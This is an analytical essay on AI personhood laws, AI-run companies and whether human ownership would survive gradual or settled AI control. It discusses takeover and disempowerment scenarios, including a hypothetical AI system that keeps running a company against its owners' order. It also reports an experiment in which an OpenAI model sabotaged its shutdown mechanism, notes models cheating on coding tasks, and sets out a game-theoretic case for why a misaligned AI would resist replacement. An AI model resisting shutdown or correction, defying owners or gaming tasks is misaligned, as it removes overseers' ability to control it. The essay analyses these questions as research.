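|---|---|
| Idaho | Enacted 2022 |
| North Dakota | Enacted 2023 |
| Utah | Enacted 2024; a legal challenge was pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Signed by the governor, April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026; recommended by a committee in April |
| Ohio, South Carolina, Washington, Missouri | Bills pending in June 2026 |
| Kentucky | Bill proposed September 2026 |

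Most of these details come from The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) covers the Oklahoma committee and the Tennessee legislature's vote, and AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports the governor's signature.

Many of the sponsors want to keep humans responsible for what AI systems do. The Oklahoma sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on AI. According to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026), the Kentucky proposal would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability. The Regulatory Review article objects that none of the laws has an expiry date and that they close the question permanently. The claim of permanence is overstated, since a state legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, though it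 may never do so.

These laws mostly restrict who can own property and leave open who can make decisions about it. The Idaho section, quoted in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to AI but preserves the status of corporations and other business entities that the state already recognised. An AI system therefore cannot own a warehouse in Idaho, but a company can, and the section does not stop the company's owners from letting an AI system run the business. The Ohio bill would go further and deny AI systems legal rights as managers as well as property owners, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*.

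### Delaware's proposed AI company

Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies, is considering a change in the other direction. Its Secretary of State and the head of a company called Norm Ai set out the plan in July 2026. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, propose an Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, which the state would first test under supervision. An AI agent would manage it. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.)

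*Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) explains that the AIC could hold and sell property, take on obligations and go to court at an AI agent's direction. But each AIC would have a single member, either a human or a company. The member would own the AIC and the AIC would own the property, so the AI agent would own nothing. If the member were a company, the humans would be another step away from the property.

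The commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that a legal form would give courts a definite entity to hold responsible and order to pay damages. The argument is reasonable, but Stan points out that one of the commentary's two authors would run the scheme and the other founded the firm building it. The draft would also exempt many of the records companies submit to regulators from Delaware's freedom of information law, making it harder for outsiders to judge the test.

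The plan is some way from becoming law. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) is a 36-page draft dated 2 June that would need the votes of three-fifths of all members of each house. On 26 October, the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee asked the state's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the bill.

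Other states already allow something similar. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites statutes in Wyoming and Tennessee that recognise organisations whose members govern them through software. Tennessee therefore denies personhood to AI but lets software take the place of human managers. The two laws are consistent because denying AI personhood limits who can be an owner, not how an owner reaches decisions.

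### How control could move while title stays

Separating human title from human control would not require a new statute. Shareholders own shares in a company, the company owns the assets, and directors manage them. Delaware requires the directors of a corporation to be human, as Arbel and colleagues note, but they can take advice from an AI system. A court might object if they openly stopped using their own judgement, but this would be hard to prove from minutes that record a proper vote.

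The rules for limited liability companies are looser. Brensing describes the legal scholar Shawn Bayern's argument that an autonomous system could in theory set one up under US law, because the law does not explicitly require a human. Another scholar, Lynn LoPucki, replied that these companies would help people evade responsibility and that legislatures should prevent such companies from being formed.

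Suppose 200 people own all the shares in a Delaware haulage company.

- **Year 1.** An AI system plans routes and suggests prices. Human managers check its suggestions and reject about one in ten.
- **Year 4.** The system also hires drivers, negotiates loans and chooses which depots to buy. The directors approve a list each month. They have overruled it a few times and lost money, so they stop.
- **Year 8.** The system takes thousands of decisions an hour. Other AI systems prepare and audit the accounts. A shareholder who doubts that a depot was worth its price receives a clear explanation, but can check it only by asking yet another AI system.
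- **Year 12.** The shareholders elect new directors, who order a return to human management. No employee knows how to run the business, the lenders deal only with the AI system, and it carries on trading in spite of the order.

Nobody has transferred a share or amended a statute in those twelve years. The company still owns the depots, the same 200 people appear on the register, and they may still receive dividends.

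The shareholders' position changes most between years 8 and 12. In year 8 they cannot evaluate the decisions, but they can still sell the depots, share out the money and close the company, just as many people who cannot evaluate what their pension fund does can still move their savings. By year 12 the shareholders have the same legal rights, but using them no longer changes what happens.

### Why this might happen across an economy

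*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that whole societies could follow a similar path without any AI system seizing power. According to the paper, two things keep the economy and the state serving human interests. People influence them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The economy and the state also need people to work, pay taxes and enforce the law, so they cannot neglect people completely. The paper suggests that this need may matter more than deliberate action, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

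Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. If AI systems did most of the work, people would lose their main source of income and with it most of their influence over what companies produce. Competition would make this shift hard to resist. A haulage company that insisted on human checks would be slower than its rivals, and investors would prefer the rivals.

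Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy, perhaps because they own capital, but have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford basic goods because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Formal human ownership fits relative disempowerment well, since people could hold every share in the economy and still be in the same position as the haulage shareholders.

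The state could change in a similar way. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers, and used AI systems in its police and army, would depend much less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that rely on oil revenue and can ignore their people. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was.

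These changes could reinforce each other. If people lost their wages and the government supported them with taxes on AI companies, they would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

The argument is about incentives and does not measure how far any of this has happened. The comparison with oil states supports the idea that a government can become less responsive when it stops needing its people's taxes. It does not show whether AI systems would then make the decisions, because humans still run those states.

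### AI-run corporations with human owners

Arbel and colleagues propose that the law officially recognize the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that AI systems run and identifiable humans own. The proposal responds to the difficulty of working out which AI system caused a harm. One request to an AI agent might set off dozens of copies and other companies' systems, most of which disappear within minutes.

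An A-corp would work roughly as follows.

1. A human registers the A-corp and discloses that he owns it. Any later change of owner has to go on the public record.
2. He gives an AI manager a digital key. Any system with the key can spend the A-corp's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits.
3. The manager gives other AI systems limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100.
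4. A bank or supplier checks the permission before dealing with them. If something goes wrong, investigators can trace the action to the A-corp and its owner.
5. Anyone harmed can sue the A-corp. The owner usually loses no more than his stake, unless he was personally at fault or misused the company.

The A-corp is also supposed to give AI systems a reason to obey the law. Whatever their goals, they need money and computing power, which they would hold through the A-corp and could lose in a lawsuit. Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to share control only with systems that have the same goals, and expect badly organised A-corps to run out of money.

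They consider the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment, and reply that A-corps should be compared with the alternative. Without them, the profits from automation might go to a few technology companies. A government could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds. Humans would also keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, so they could ban A-corps from critical industries or limit their size.

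The first part of this reply is quite strong. A public register of owners would make AI-run businesses easier to tax and supervise than the haulage company, whose records look like those of any other firm. But the second part assumes that votes will still determine what governments do, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. An A-corp could be a good way to regulate AI systems while governments are effective, but could offer little protection if governments stop being effective.

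*How to Count AIs* accepts in a footnote that an owner whose interests diverge from the AI manager's might take all the A-corp's assets as dividends and close it down. An owner who can do this has real control, even if he never makes an ordinary business decision. An owner who can cancel the key at any time therefore resembles the haulage shareholders in year 8, but if only the AI manager can cancel it, he is closer to the shareholders in year 12.

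Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, object to this approach. They think that companies run only by machines would in practice give AI systems the rights of corporations, and that almost any such grant is a slippery slope towards human disempowerment. They want the law to require that natural persons control AI systems. This requirement would address control directly, whereas the state laws on personhood protect only title. But it would be hard to enforce, because the directors in year 4 could have claimed to be in control. Brensing suggests a compromise in which AI systems run operating companies that belong to a holding company under human control.

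### Fiction or bare title

If the haulage company reached year 12, its shareholders would still own it, though people might well call their ownership a legal fiction. The courts, the tax office and any buyer of the shares would treat them as the owners, and that is what ownership in law means. It would be wrong to infer that they controlled the business. The law does not generally make that inference, since it allows a small child to own a farm.

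Fictions could still develop around the title. Suppose the minutes say that the directors considered a proposal and decided to adopt it. If judges knew that no director could have understood the proposal but still treated the minutes as a record of human judgement, they would be relying on a statement they knew was false. The old statement that a trespass had happened "with Force and Arms" was a similar formula.

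Liability could produce another fiction. Brensing argues that once AI systems pursue goals independently, the law will hold developers and owners responsible in an increasingly "formal" sense, detached from any real authority to decide. A court would be relying on a fiction if it justified this by saying that the owner chose the harmful act. It could avoid the fiction by reasoning that whoever profits from an AI system should pay for the damage it does.

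Arbel and colleagues call the A-corp a "legal-fictional" person, meaning only that it would be a person in the way any company is.

| | John Doe's lawsuit | Bare title | Haulage company in year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the official statement false? | Yes | No | No |
| Who benefits? | The landowner | Someone other than the title holder | The shareholders, if dividends continue |
| Who has control? | The landowner | Usually the person who benefits | The AI system |
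| Does the law protect whoever has control? | Yes | Usually | No |

Bare title is the closer comparison, because the title is real and someone or something else has control. But a court will enforce a beneficiary's rights against a trustee who holds bare title, whereas an AI system could not ask a court for anything. The AI's control would depend entirely on practical facts, such as its speed and the lack of anyone else who could do the work.

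Unlike most holders of a bare title, the shareholders might also be doing very well financially. They would then resemble a Victorian wife who received income from settled property but could not sell it, except that she had trustees whom a court could supervise.

The haulage shareholders are best described as having title and benefit without control. Owners in what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment would be in the same legal position. If the dividends also stopped, the shareholders would hold a bare title.

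### When AI control would be settled

Handing decisions to an AI system does not settle who controls the property. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes permanent human disempowerment as the permanent loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way of restoring it. The paper stresses that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, because people may keep effective rights to decide, other options, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

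Adapted to property, this gives a fairly strict definition. AI control over an asset is settled if:

1. AI systems take all the important decisions about it;
2. the owners cannot in practice take those decisions back, replace the systems, or sell or close the business;
3. no court, regulator or legislature can do it for them; and
4. there is no realistic prospect that this will change.

The haulage company may not meet the third condition even in year 12. A court could appoint someone to seize the depots, freeze the bank accounts and cut off the computers. The shareholders might lose most of their money, but the AI system would lose control. So AI control of a single company can hardly be settled while the state still works. To be settled, it would have to extend to the state as well, so the political half of *Gradual Disempowerment* is relevant to this question about property.

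Present evidence falls far short of this definition. Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, is an example of delegation. Quinn reports that an AI agent called Luna hires the shop's employees and decides its stock, prices and daily operations. But the shop opened in April 2026 as an experiment in how much of a business AI can manage, and the people who set it up can presumably end it.

Arbel and colleagues cite experiments from July 2025 that bear on whether humans could take back control. An OpenAI model called o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the researchers told it to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to be shut down. The result is worrying for anyone who relies on an off switch, but it is far from settled control by the AI, since the researchers could change the instructions and run the test again.

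Better AI performance would not be enough to show settled control either. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to control them, but say neither has an agreed measure. They add that a widening gap would not by itself prove that control had become inadequate.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Both figures would be useful measures of delegation. To find out whether owners could reverse that delegation, researchers would also need to know how often owners had tried to overrule or replace an AI system, and what happened when they did.

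If owners never tried to overrule the AI system, that would prove little about whether they could, because satisfied owners and powerless ones would leave much the same record. Similarly, nobody can be sure what would happen if a monarch refused royal assent. A haulage company run by an AI system could learn more by having its human staff run the business for a week each year with the system switched off.

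## Whether formal human ownership would be abolished

If AI systems controlled both the haulage company and the state, so that nobody could take control back, the 200 shareholders would still be on the company's register. Writers on this kind of future rarely expect a legislature to remove them from it. They disagree about whether anyone would still respect the register and how much of the economy it would cover.

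### Title is ignored

The bleakest prediction is that human property rights would no longer have any effect. In *On Owning Galaxies*, Lermen (2026) ridicules the belief that shares in AI companies will one day buy moons and galaxies. Lermen describes property rights as only "entries in government databases" and argues that they always depend on somebody's power to enforce them, and that a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) would have more power than any state.

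Lermen imagines a chief executive who has made a superintelligence loyal to himself. The board has a legal right to remove him, but he has no reason to leave. A superintelligence with its own goals would have no reason to obey the board either. It might not even have to break the law, because it could persuade people to sign away their property. Lermen accepts that several AI systems might respect one another's property, as countries follow treaties that suit them, but sees no reason for them to include humans.

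If this is right, nobody would need to abolish human ownership. Parliament ended copyhold by statute because the courts would otherwise have kept enforcing the lord's rights. A superintelligence that could ignore the courts could leave the register unchanged.

The most developed reply appears to be by Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the forecast *AI 2027*. Lermen addresses the reply's author as someone the post had listed as "perhaps" believing in galaxy ownership, and Alexander is the only person on the list with that qualifier.

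Alexander agrees that nobody would get anything if AI systems were misaligned, meaning they pursued goals their makers did not intend. But an aligned superintelligence might follow the same kind of written specification that companies give their models now. It would serve its users, obey national law, and defer to a corporate board that might later include the government. He doubts that anyone would have much time to change this approach between the arrival of an AI system that works like a good remote employee and the arrival of superintelligence. Money could therefore keep its value, partly because the people in charge would be rich and partly because nobody would have time for a revolution.

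Other commenters objected that current models cheat on programming tasks, so they have not really absorbed their specifications. Alexander answered that he was describing one way things could go well. Another commenter thought that the shareholders in *AI 2027* lose all importance to a small committee. In response, Alexander quoted a passage in which investors become trillionaires but stay below "the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs". The investors in that passage are still wealthy, but their shares give them no control.

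Alexander does not think this future is likely. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* describes a "tiny shoreline" of futures, between annihilation and abundance for all, in which a few oligarchs keep everything. *Dos Capital* is more sceptical, and asks why anyone should expect property rights to last even under normal conditions on Earth.

Much of this dispute is about alignment. Lermen is right that a property title is worth no more than its enforcement, but strong parties often respect the property of weak ones. A large company pays rent to a small landlord because it cannot overpower the state and because it needs the courts to enforce its own contracts. Lermen's argument therefore works best for a single AI system stronger than everyone else combined. If several AI systems had comparable power, they might want property law for themselves, and it would matter whether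 they could easily exclude humans from it.

### Title shrinks

Human owners could also keep everything they have and still end up with a very small share of the economy. The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes this argument in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), using the history of the landed aristocracy. In 1750 aristocrats owned most of the capital and ran the government, and industry needed enormous investment, so they should have been in an ideal position to profit from industrialization. Within 100 to 200 years they had lost their dominance, in many countries without violence.

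Millidge gives several reasons. Wealth moved from land into factories and railways, which aristocrats did not understand. They could not protect themselves by buying a share of everything, because most of the growth came from new firms, and successful founders often needed little outside money. Even today an investor cannot buy a small piece of every start-up.

Landlords also lost the ability to charge the most their tenants could pay. A landlord knew what a field would yield, so he could set a rent that took nearly all the farmer's surplus. But he did not know what a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept most of the profit. Millidge expects human investors to know even less about what AI systems can earn.

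Even a small loss of this kind is enough to change who owns the economy if it recurs. If human owners lose 1% of their share to AI systems in each round of investment, their share after *n* rounds is 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls to half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks existing owners have probably captured less than half of the value in past economic revolutions. If human owners kept exactly half of their share in each round, it would fall below 1% in seven rounds.

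This calculation assumes that wealth never flows back to people. If a tax returned 1% of the AI systems' wealth to people in each round, while people continued to lose 1% of theirs, the human share would settle at one half. Alexander, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, thinks it pretty likely that governments would step in, because voters might be less tolerant of immortal, unemployed plutocrats than of today's rich. So the long-run share depends at least as much on who controls taxation as on how well people invest.

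Some readers of Millidge's essay replied that the heirs of the European nobility are still rich on average. For example, the families behind the Grosvenor and Cadogan estates, which challenged the leasehold reforms of 2024, are still rich because London grew over land they already owned. Other readers objected that people notice the families who kept their estates and forget those who lost them to revolution, conquest or land reform. In any case, Millidge is making a claim about relative power, and accepts that people could live much better than they do now while their share of the economy shrinks.

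English law also weakens the comparison, because many aristocrats held only a life interest in their estates under a family settlement. Until the Settled Land Act 1882, they generally could not sell the estate and put the money into railways unless the settlement or a court allowed it. Some of their apparent failure to adapt was therefore due to a legal restriction, whereas an ordinary shareholder today can sell at any time.

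The prediction also depends on AI systems being able to accumulate wealth. Under present law they own nothing, so any wealth that leaked away would legally belong to a company or person, even if an AI system decided how to spend it. Millidge's last reason, that investors would lose control to AI managers, does not require AI systems to own anything. Investors already have little power over the managers of their companies, and AI managers would be faster and better informed. Millidge expects this loss of control to come well before humans become minority owners, behind "the facade of an old system".

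Human title could shrink in this way without any legislation. Before Justinian abolished Quiritary title, it usually disappeared through the passage of time, and human shareholdings could become unimportant just as quietly.

### Title lasts

#### Hanson's retirement country

The economist Robin Hanson gave an early argument for the survival of human property in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He had asked some students what kind of robots they would like in the future, and thought most were mistaken to want weak, stupid ones. A person choosing a country to retire in, he argued, looks for cheap goods and neighbours who will not rob him, not for neighbours who are feeble or share his values. Humans who could no longer compete with robots would be in the same position, and would mostly need the robots to be "law-abiding enough to respect our property rights".

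Hanson's argument requires that the robots use the same law among themselves as they use with humans. A retiree abroad is fairly safe because the courts that protect his house also protect the locals' houses. If the robots had a separate system for their own property, as Lermen expects they will, they could abolish human ownership without affecting their own.

#### Assadi's argument from precedent

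*The case for AI property rights*, last revised in January 2026, is by Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. It proposes that AI systems with lasting goals be allowed to earn wages and own property. It argues that they would then hesitate to take human property, because each would fear that its own would be taken next.

Assadi's example is Alaska, where the property outside federal ownership is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and divide the wealth, and they could win a war if Alaskans resisted. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because nobody elsewhere would feel safe afterwards, and people would stop working and investing. In episode 48 of the AXRP podcast, Assadi told the interviewer, Daniel Filan, that industrial output in Bolshevik Russia fell by about 80% and the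 grain harvest by 40% after the government confiscated land and factories. A civil war was going on at the same time, so confiscation can't account for the whole decline.

Filan raised the objection that AI systems could confiscate property only from those who produce nothing, so useful systems would have no reason to worry. Assadi replied that a system useful today will one day be obsolete and will want to keep its savings. Even the most advanced systems might hold back from confiscation, because weaker systems they employed could strike or demand more pay.

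Assadi describes three cases in which the argument fails:

- **One AI system becomes far stronger than everyone else.** It has no partners to frighten. Assadi gives a 5 to 10% chance that AI systems improve their own software fast enough for this, because they would have to do it without new chips or outside data.
- **AI systems become so good at coordinating that they can act together against humans.** Property exists to solve coordination problems, so they would no longer need it. Assadi expects them to coordinate better than people do but still to hide information and break promises.
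- **AI systems treat the line between AI and human as the natural place to divide.** They could then agree to respect property only among themselves. Assadi thinks this is most likely if people deny them rights, because they would all have the same grievance.

Australia's history is a problem for Assadi's view. Colonists there took land from Aboriginal people on a vast scale while scrupulously respecting one another's titles. They do not seem to have worried that they would be next, because the law treated the people they dispossessed as having no title to lose. Assadi calls a similar case, the British seizure of Tasmania, the most plausible example of a total confiscation that benefited those who carried it out. Assadi concludes that humans would be in most danger if a powerful, separate society of AI systems appeared suddenly, and safer if many kinds of AI system joined the human economy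 gradually.

That lesson is reasonable, but it depends heavily on how the AI systems would classify people. Settlers also lived beside Aboriginal people for generations, and many employed them, without accepting Aboriginal ownership of the land.

Fear of setting a precedent also protects owners less when confiscation is partial or compensated. Parliament has been reducing the rights of English freeholders since 1967, and the 1922 Act ended the title of every lord of a manor. Investors did not conclude that all property in England was unsafe. AI systems could probably buy out human owners on poor terms without alarming each other very much.

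Assadi's proposal would end human ownership of AI systems, though people would keep land and companies. Assadi told Filan that this resembles the end of slavery. The comparison is useful for the legal question, whatever one thinks of it morally. The Slavery Abolition Act received royal assent on 28 August 1833, the same day as the Fines and Recoveries Act. Slave owners had control and profit as well as bare title, and Parliament paid them £20 million to give up their ownership. If a human legislature ever abolishes a form of ownership because of AI, ownership of AI systems seems the most likely candidate.

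#### Salib and Goldstein's model

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein, makes a similar proposal on different grounds. It considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable tasks. Under present law, such a system belongs to the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by only 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The system can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

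These invented numbers illustrate the structure. Each pair gives the value of an outcome first to the humans and then to the AI system.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI system keeps the peace, humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If it attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The AI system faces the same payoffs, so both attack and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

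Salib and Goldstein argue that a promise not to shut the AI system down would not prevent conflict, because humans could not credibly commit to it and it would benefit one side only at the other's expense. Both sides gain from a contract. People might trade computing power for a cancer cure, for example, and then make another deal. If years of trade raise the value of peace from 3 to 10 for each side, an attack worth 4 is no longer attractive. The AI system would also need property rights, to keep what it earned, and the right to sue people who harmed it. Salib and Goldstein think it could probably do without the vote.

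Rights could make peace possible but would not guarantee it, because mutual attack remains possible even in the improved game. A side that expects an attack still gets 1 by attacking and 0 by waiting. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models the conflict similarly. In its model, peace can be stable if the AI system would gain less from confrontation than from cooperation; otherwise, conflict is the only stable outcome.

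The argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* depends on several assumptions:

- AI systems are at least somewhat misaligned and can plan strategically.
- Both sides respond rationally to their incentives and expect to keep trading.
- Courts enforce AI systems' contracts against humans, including the companies that built the systems.
- Humans still have something worth buying.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. Salib and Goldstein answer that humans may keep a comparative advantage even if AI systems are better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can do research worth £1,000 or bookkeeping worth £50, and a person can do bookkeeping worth £20. The AI system loses money if it does its own bookkeeping, so it should hire the person. The economics is sound, but the person cannot earn more than £20 an hour. If the land and energy that keep him alive would be worth more to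 a data centre, he could be unable to afford them despite his comparative advantage.

Assadi's version does not depend on human labour having any value, since people could live on rents and dividends. Assadi also thinks property rights would encourage companies to solve alignment, because they could recover the cost of training only from AI systems that were willing to pay them back. Filan pointed out that a company able to create such a system could presumably make it respect human property too. Assadi answered that later generations of AI might drift from the first generation's values.

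*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that AI systems should own their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing power they need, and that they should never be able to lose either. This would resemble an entail, which kept landowners from giving up their land. English landowners and their lawyers eventually found a way around entails with the judges' help, and an AI system might look for a way around this restriction if it wanted to borrow against its computers.

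### Title lasts but a guardian exercises it

Existing law suggests another outcome, in which people keep their property and its income but lose the right to manage it. Suppose one of the haulage company's shareholders lives in England and develops dementia. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, the Court of Protection can appoint a deputy to manage her property. The deputy can sell her shares or vote with them, but she remains the owner and the dividends are hers.

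The Act protects her in several ways. The court must assume she can decide for herself until somebody shows otherwise, and an unwise decision is not enough to show it. The deputy must act in her best interests and has no power over a decision he has reason to think she can make. The court can require him to report to a public official and to provide security in case he misuses her money.

An AI system could not be her deputy today, because the Act requires an adult human or, for property, a trust corporation, usually a company that meets certain legal conditions. But nothing obvious stops a trust corporation from relying on an AI system, as the haulage company's directors did.

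The other shareholders are healthy adults, so the court has no power to appoint anyone for them. The test in the Act requires "an impairment of, or a disturbance in the functioning of, the mind or brain". Being unable to follow thousands of decisions an hour is not such an impairment. To extend guardianship to ordinary owners, Parliament would have to replace this test with a comparison between the owner's judgement and an AI system's. Almost everyone might fail the new test, and unlike a patient who recovers, they would have no prospect of passing it later.

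Owners could also reach much the same position by agreement. Each could give power of attorney to a company that used an AI system to manage his investments, because the system got better returns. He could cancel the power and move his money elsewhere, but that would help him little if every alternative also depended on AI systems he could not control.

Guardianship has often outlasted the reasons for it. In the second century, Gaius wrote that adult Roman women managed their own affairs and that their guardians consented only as a matter of form, sometimes because a magistrate forced them to. The restraint on anticipation also outlasted its purpose, but it still limited what married women could do with their property.

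Under English law, a child cannot hold legal title to land, so trustees hold it for the child's benefit. A legislature that copied this arrangement for adults would abolish their legal ownership and leave them with only the benefit. If it copied the rules for deputies instead, adults would remain the registered owners. The second method would take less work and would probably cause less alarm.

### Applying the conditions for abolition

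The table below applies the four conditions from the history of older forms to AI. This is an inference from a small number of mostly English cases, and the predictions above do not rely on it.

| Condition | While humans control the state | After AI control is settled |
|---|---|---|
| The form is costly | Sometimes, if owners slow a business down | Only if owners still receive real resources |
| A substitute is ready | No, because AI systems cannot own property | AI systems could create one |
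| Others can change the law | Mostly no, because voters and owners overlap | Yes, in practice |
| Holders lose little or are paid | No, they would lose a great deal | They lose little if the title is bare, but cannot enforce payment |

#### Cost

Landowners paid for every common recovery, so they noticed how wasteful it was. Human ownership of an AI-run company might be much less of a burden. A board could approve a list of decisions once a month, and an AI system that could disregard the shareholders would lose nothing by leaving them on the register. In that case human title would resemble the Crown's title to English land, which survives mainly because it inconveniences so few people.

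If shareholders still received a large part of the company's output as dividends, however, an AI system would lose resources it could use for other purposes. Owners with plenty of income and no control, who seem best off, could therefore be the most exposed to abolition. Owners with an empty title would be less exposed, but they would also have less income.

#### A substitute

A statute that takes away a title has to name a new owner, and at present no AI system could be one. If a legislature abolished the shareholders' title without naming a new owner, the shares would probably go to the state, as ownerless property generally does. Either the state or some new kind of legal person would then have to fill the roles that human owners fill now, such as being a party that others can sue.

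Assadi supports AI property rights, as do Salib and Goldstein. They expect these rights to protect people, and they may be right about the incentives. But the rights would also remove a practical obstacle to abolishing human title later, because AIs could then hold the title instead.

#### Who would legislate

A human parliament that abolished formal human ownership would be voting away its own constituents' property. An all-male Parliament gave up husbands' rights over their wives' property, but its members had daughters who stood to gain. Voters would need some comparable reason to transfer their own savings to AI systems.

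Many voters own very little and might well support taking property from the rich, as in Alexander's prediction about taxing plutocrats. Such taxes would move wealth from some humans to others, or to a government that humans elect, so formal human ownership would continue with different owners.

If AI systems controlled parliament, its vote would be a formality, like the monarch's assent. Members might still debate and pass a bill, but an AI system would already have settled the result. That system would need a reason to want a statute abolishing formal human ownership. In 1660 Parliament wanted a statute because landowners feared that the old feudal law might return. Under settled AI control, nobody could bring back the old law of ownership, so this motive would be missing.

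Several AI systems might still seek clear titles against one another, as landowners did in 1833. A single system reorganising all of the law might also abolish human ownership for tidiness, as Justinian did with the Quiritary title. These seem the most plausible routes to a statute, and neither depends on human ownership causing much trouble.

#### Whether compensation could be enforced

The lords of manors could sue for their compensation in 1926, and Charles II had ministers and officials to collect his excise. But once AI control was settled, human owners would have no independent court to go to. Salib and Goldstein similarly argue that ordinary courts could not enforce a treaty in which humans and AI systems promise not to destroy each other, because after a breach nobody would be left to bring a suit.

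Payment in advance would not remove the problem, because the owners would then depend on the AI systems to respect whatever money, land, or other shares they received. Scottish superiors could safely exchange feuduty for a lump sum because the courts protected money as well as they had protected the feuduty. Compensation has value only if some other form of property is more secure than the one the owner gives up.

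Other AI systems might enforce the bargain because they feared the precedent of a broken promise, but that fear would also give them much the same reason to protect the original title. Without their help, humans could make an enforceable bargain only while they still controlled the courts, when they would have little reason to sell.
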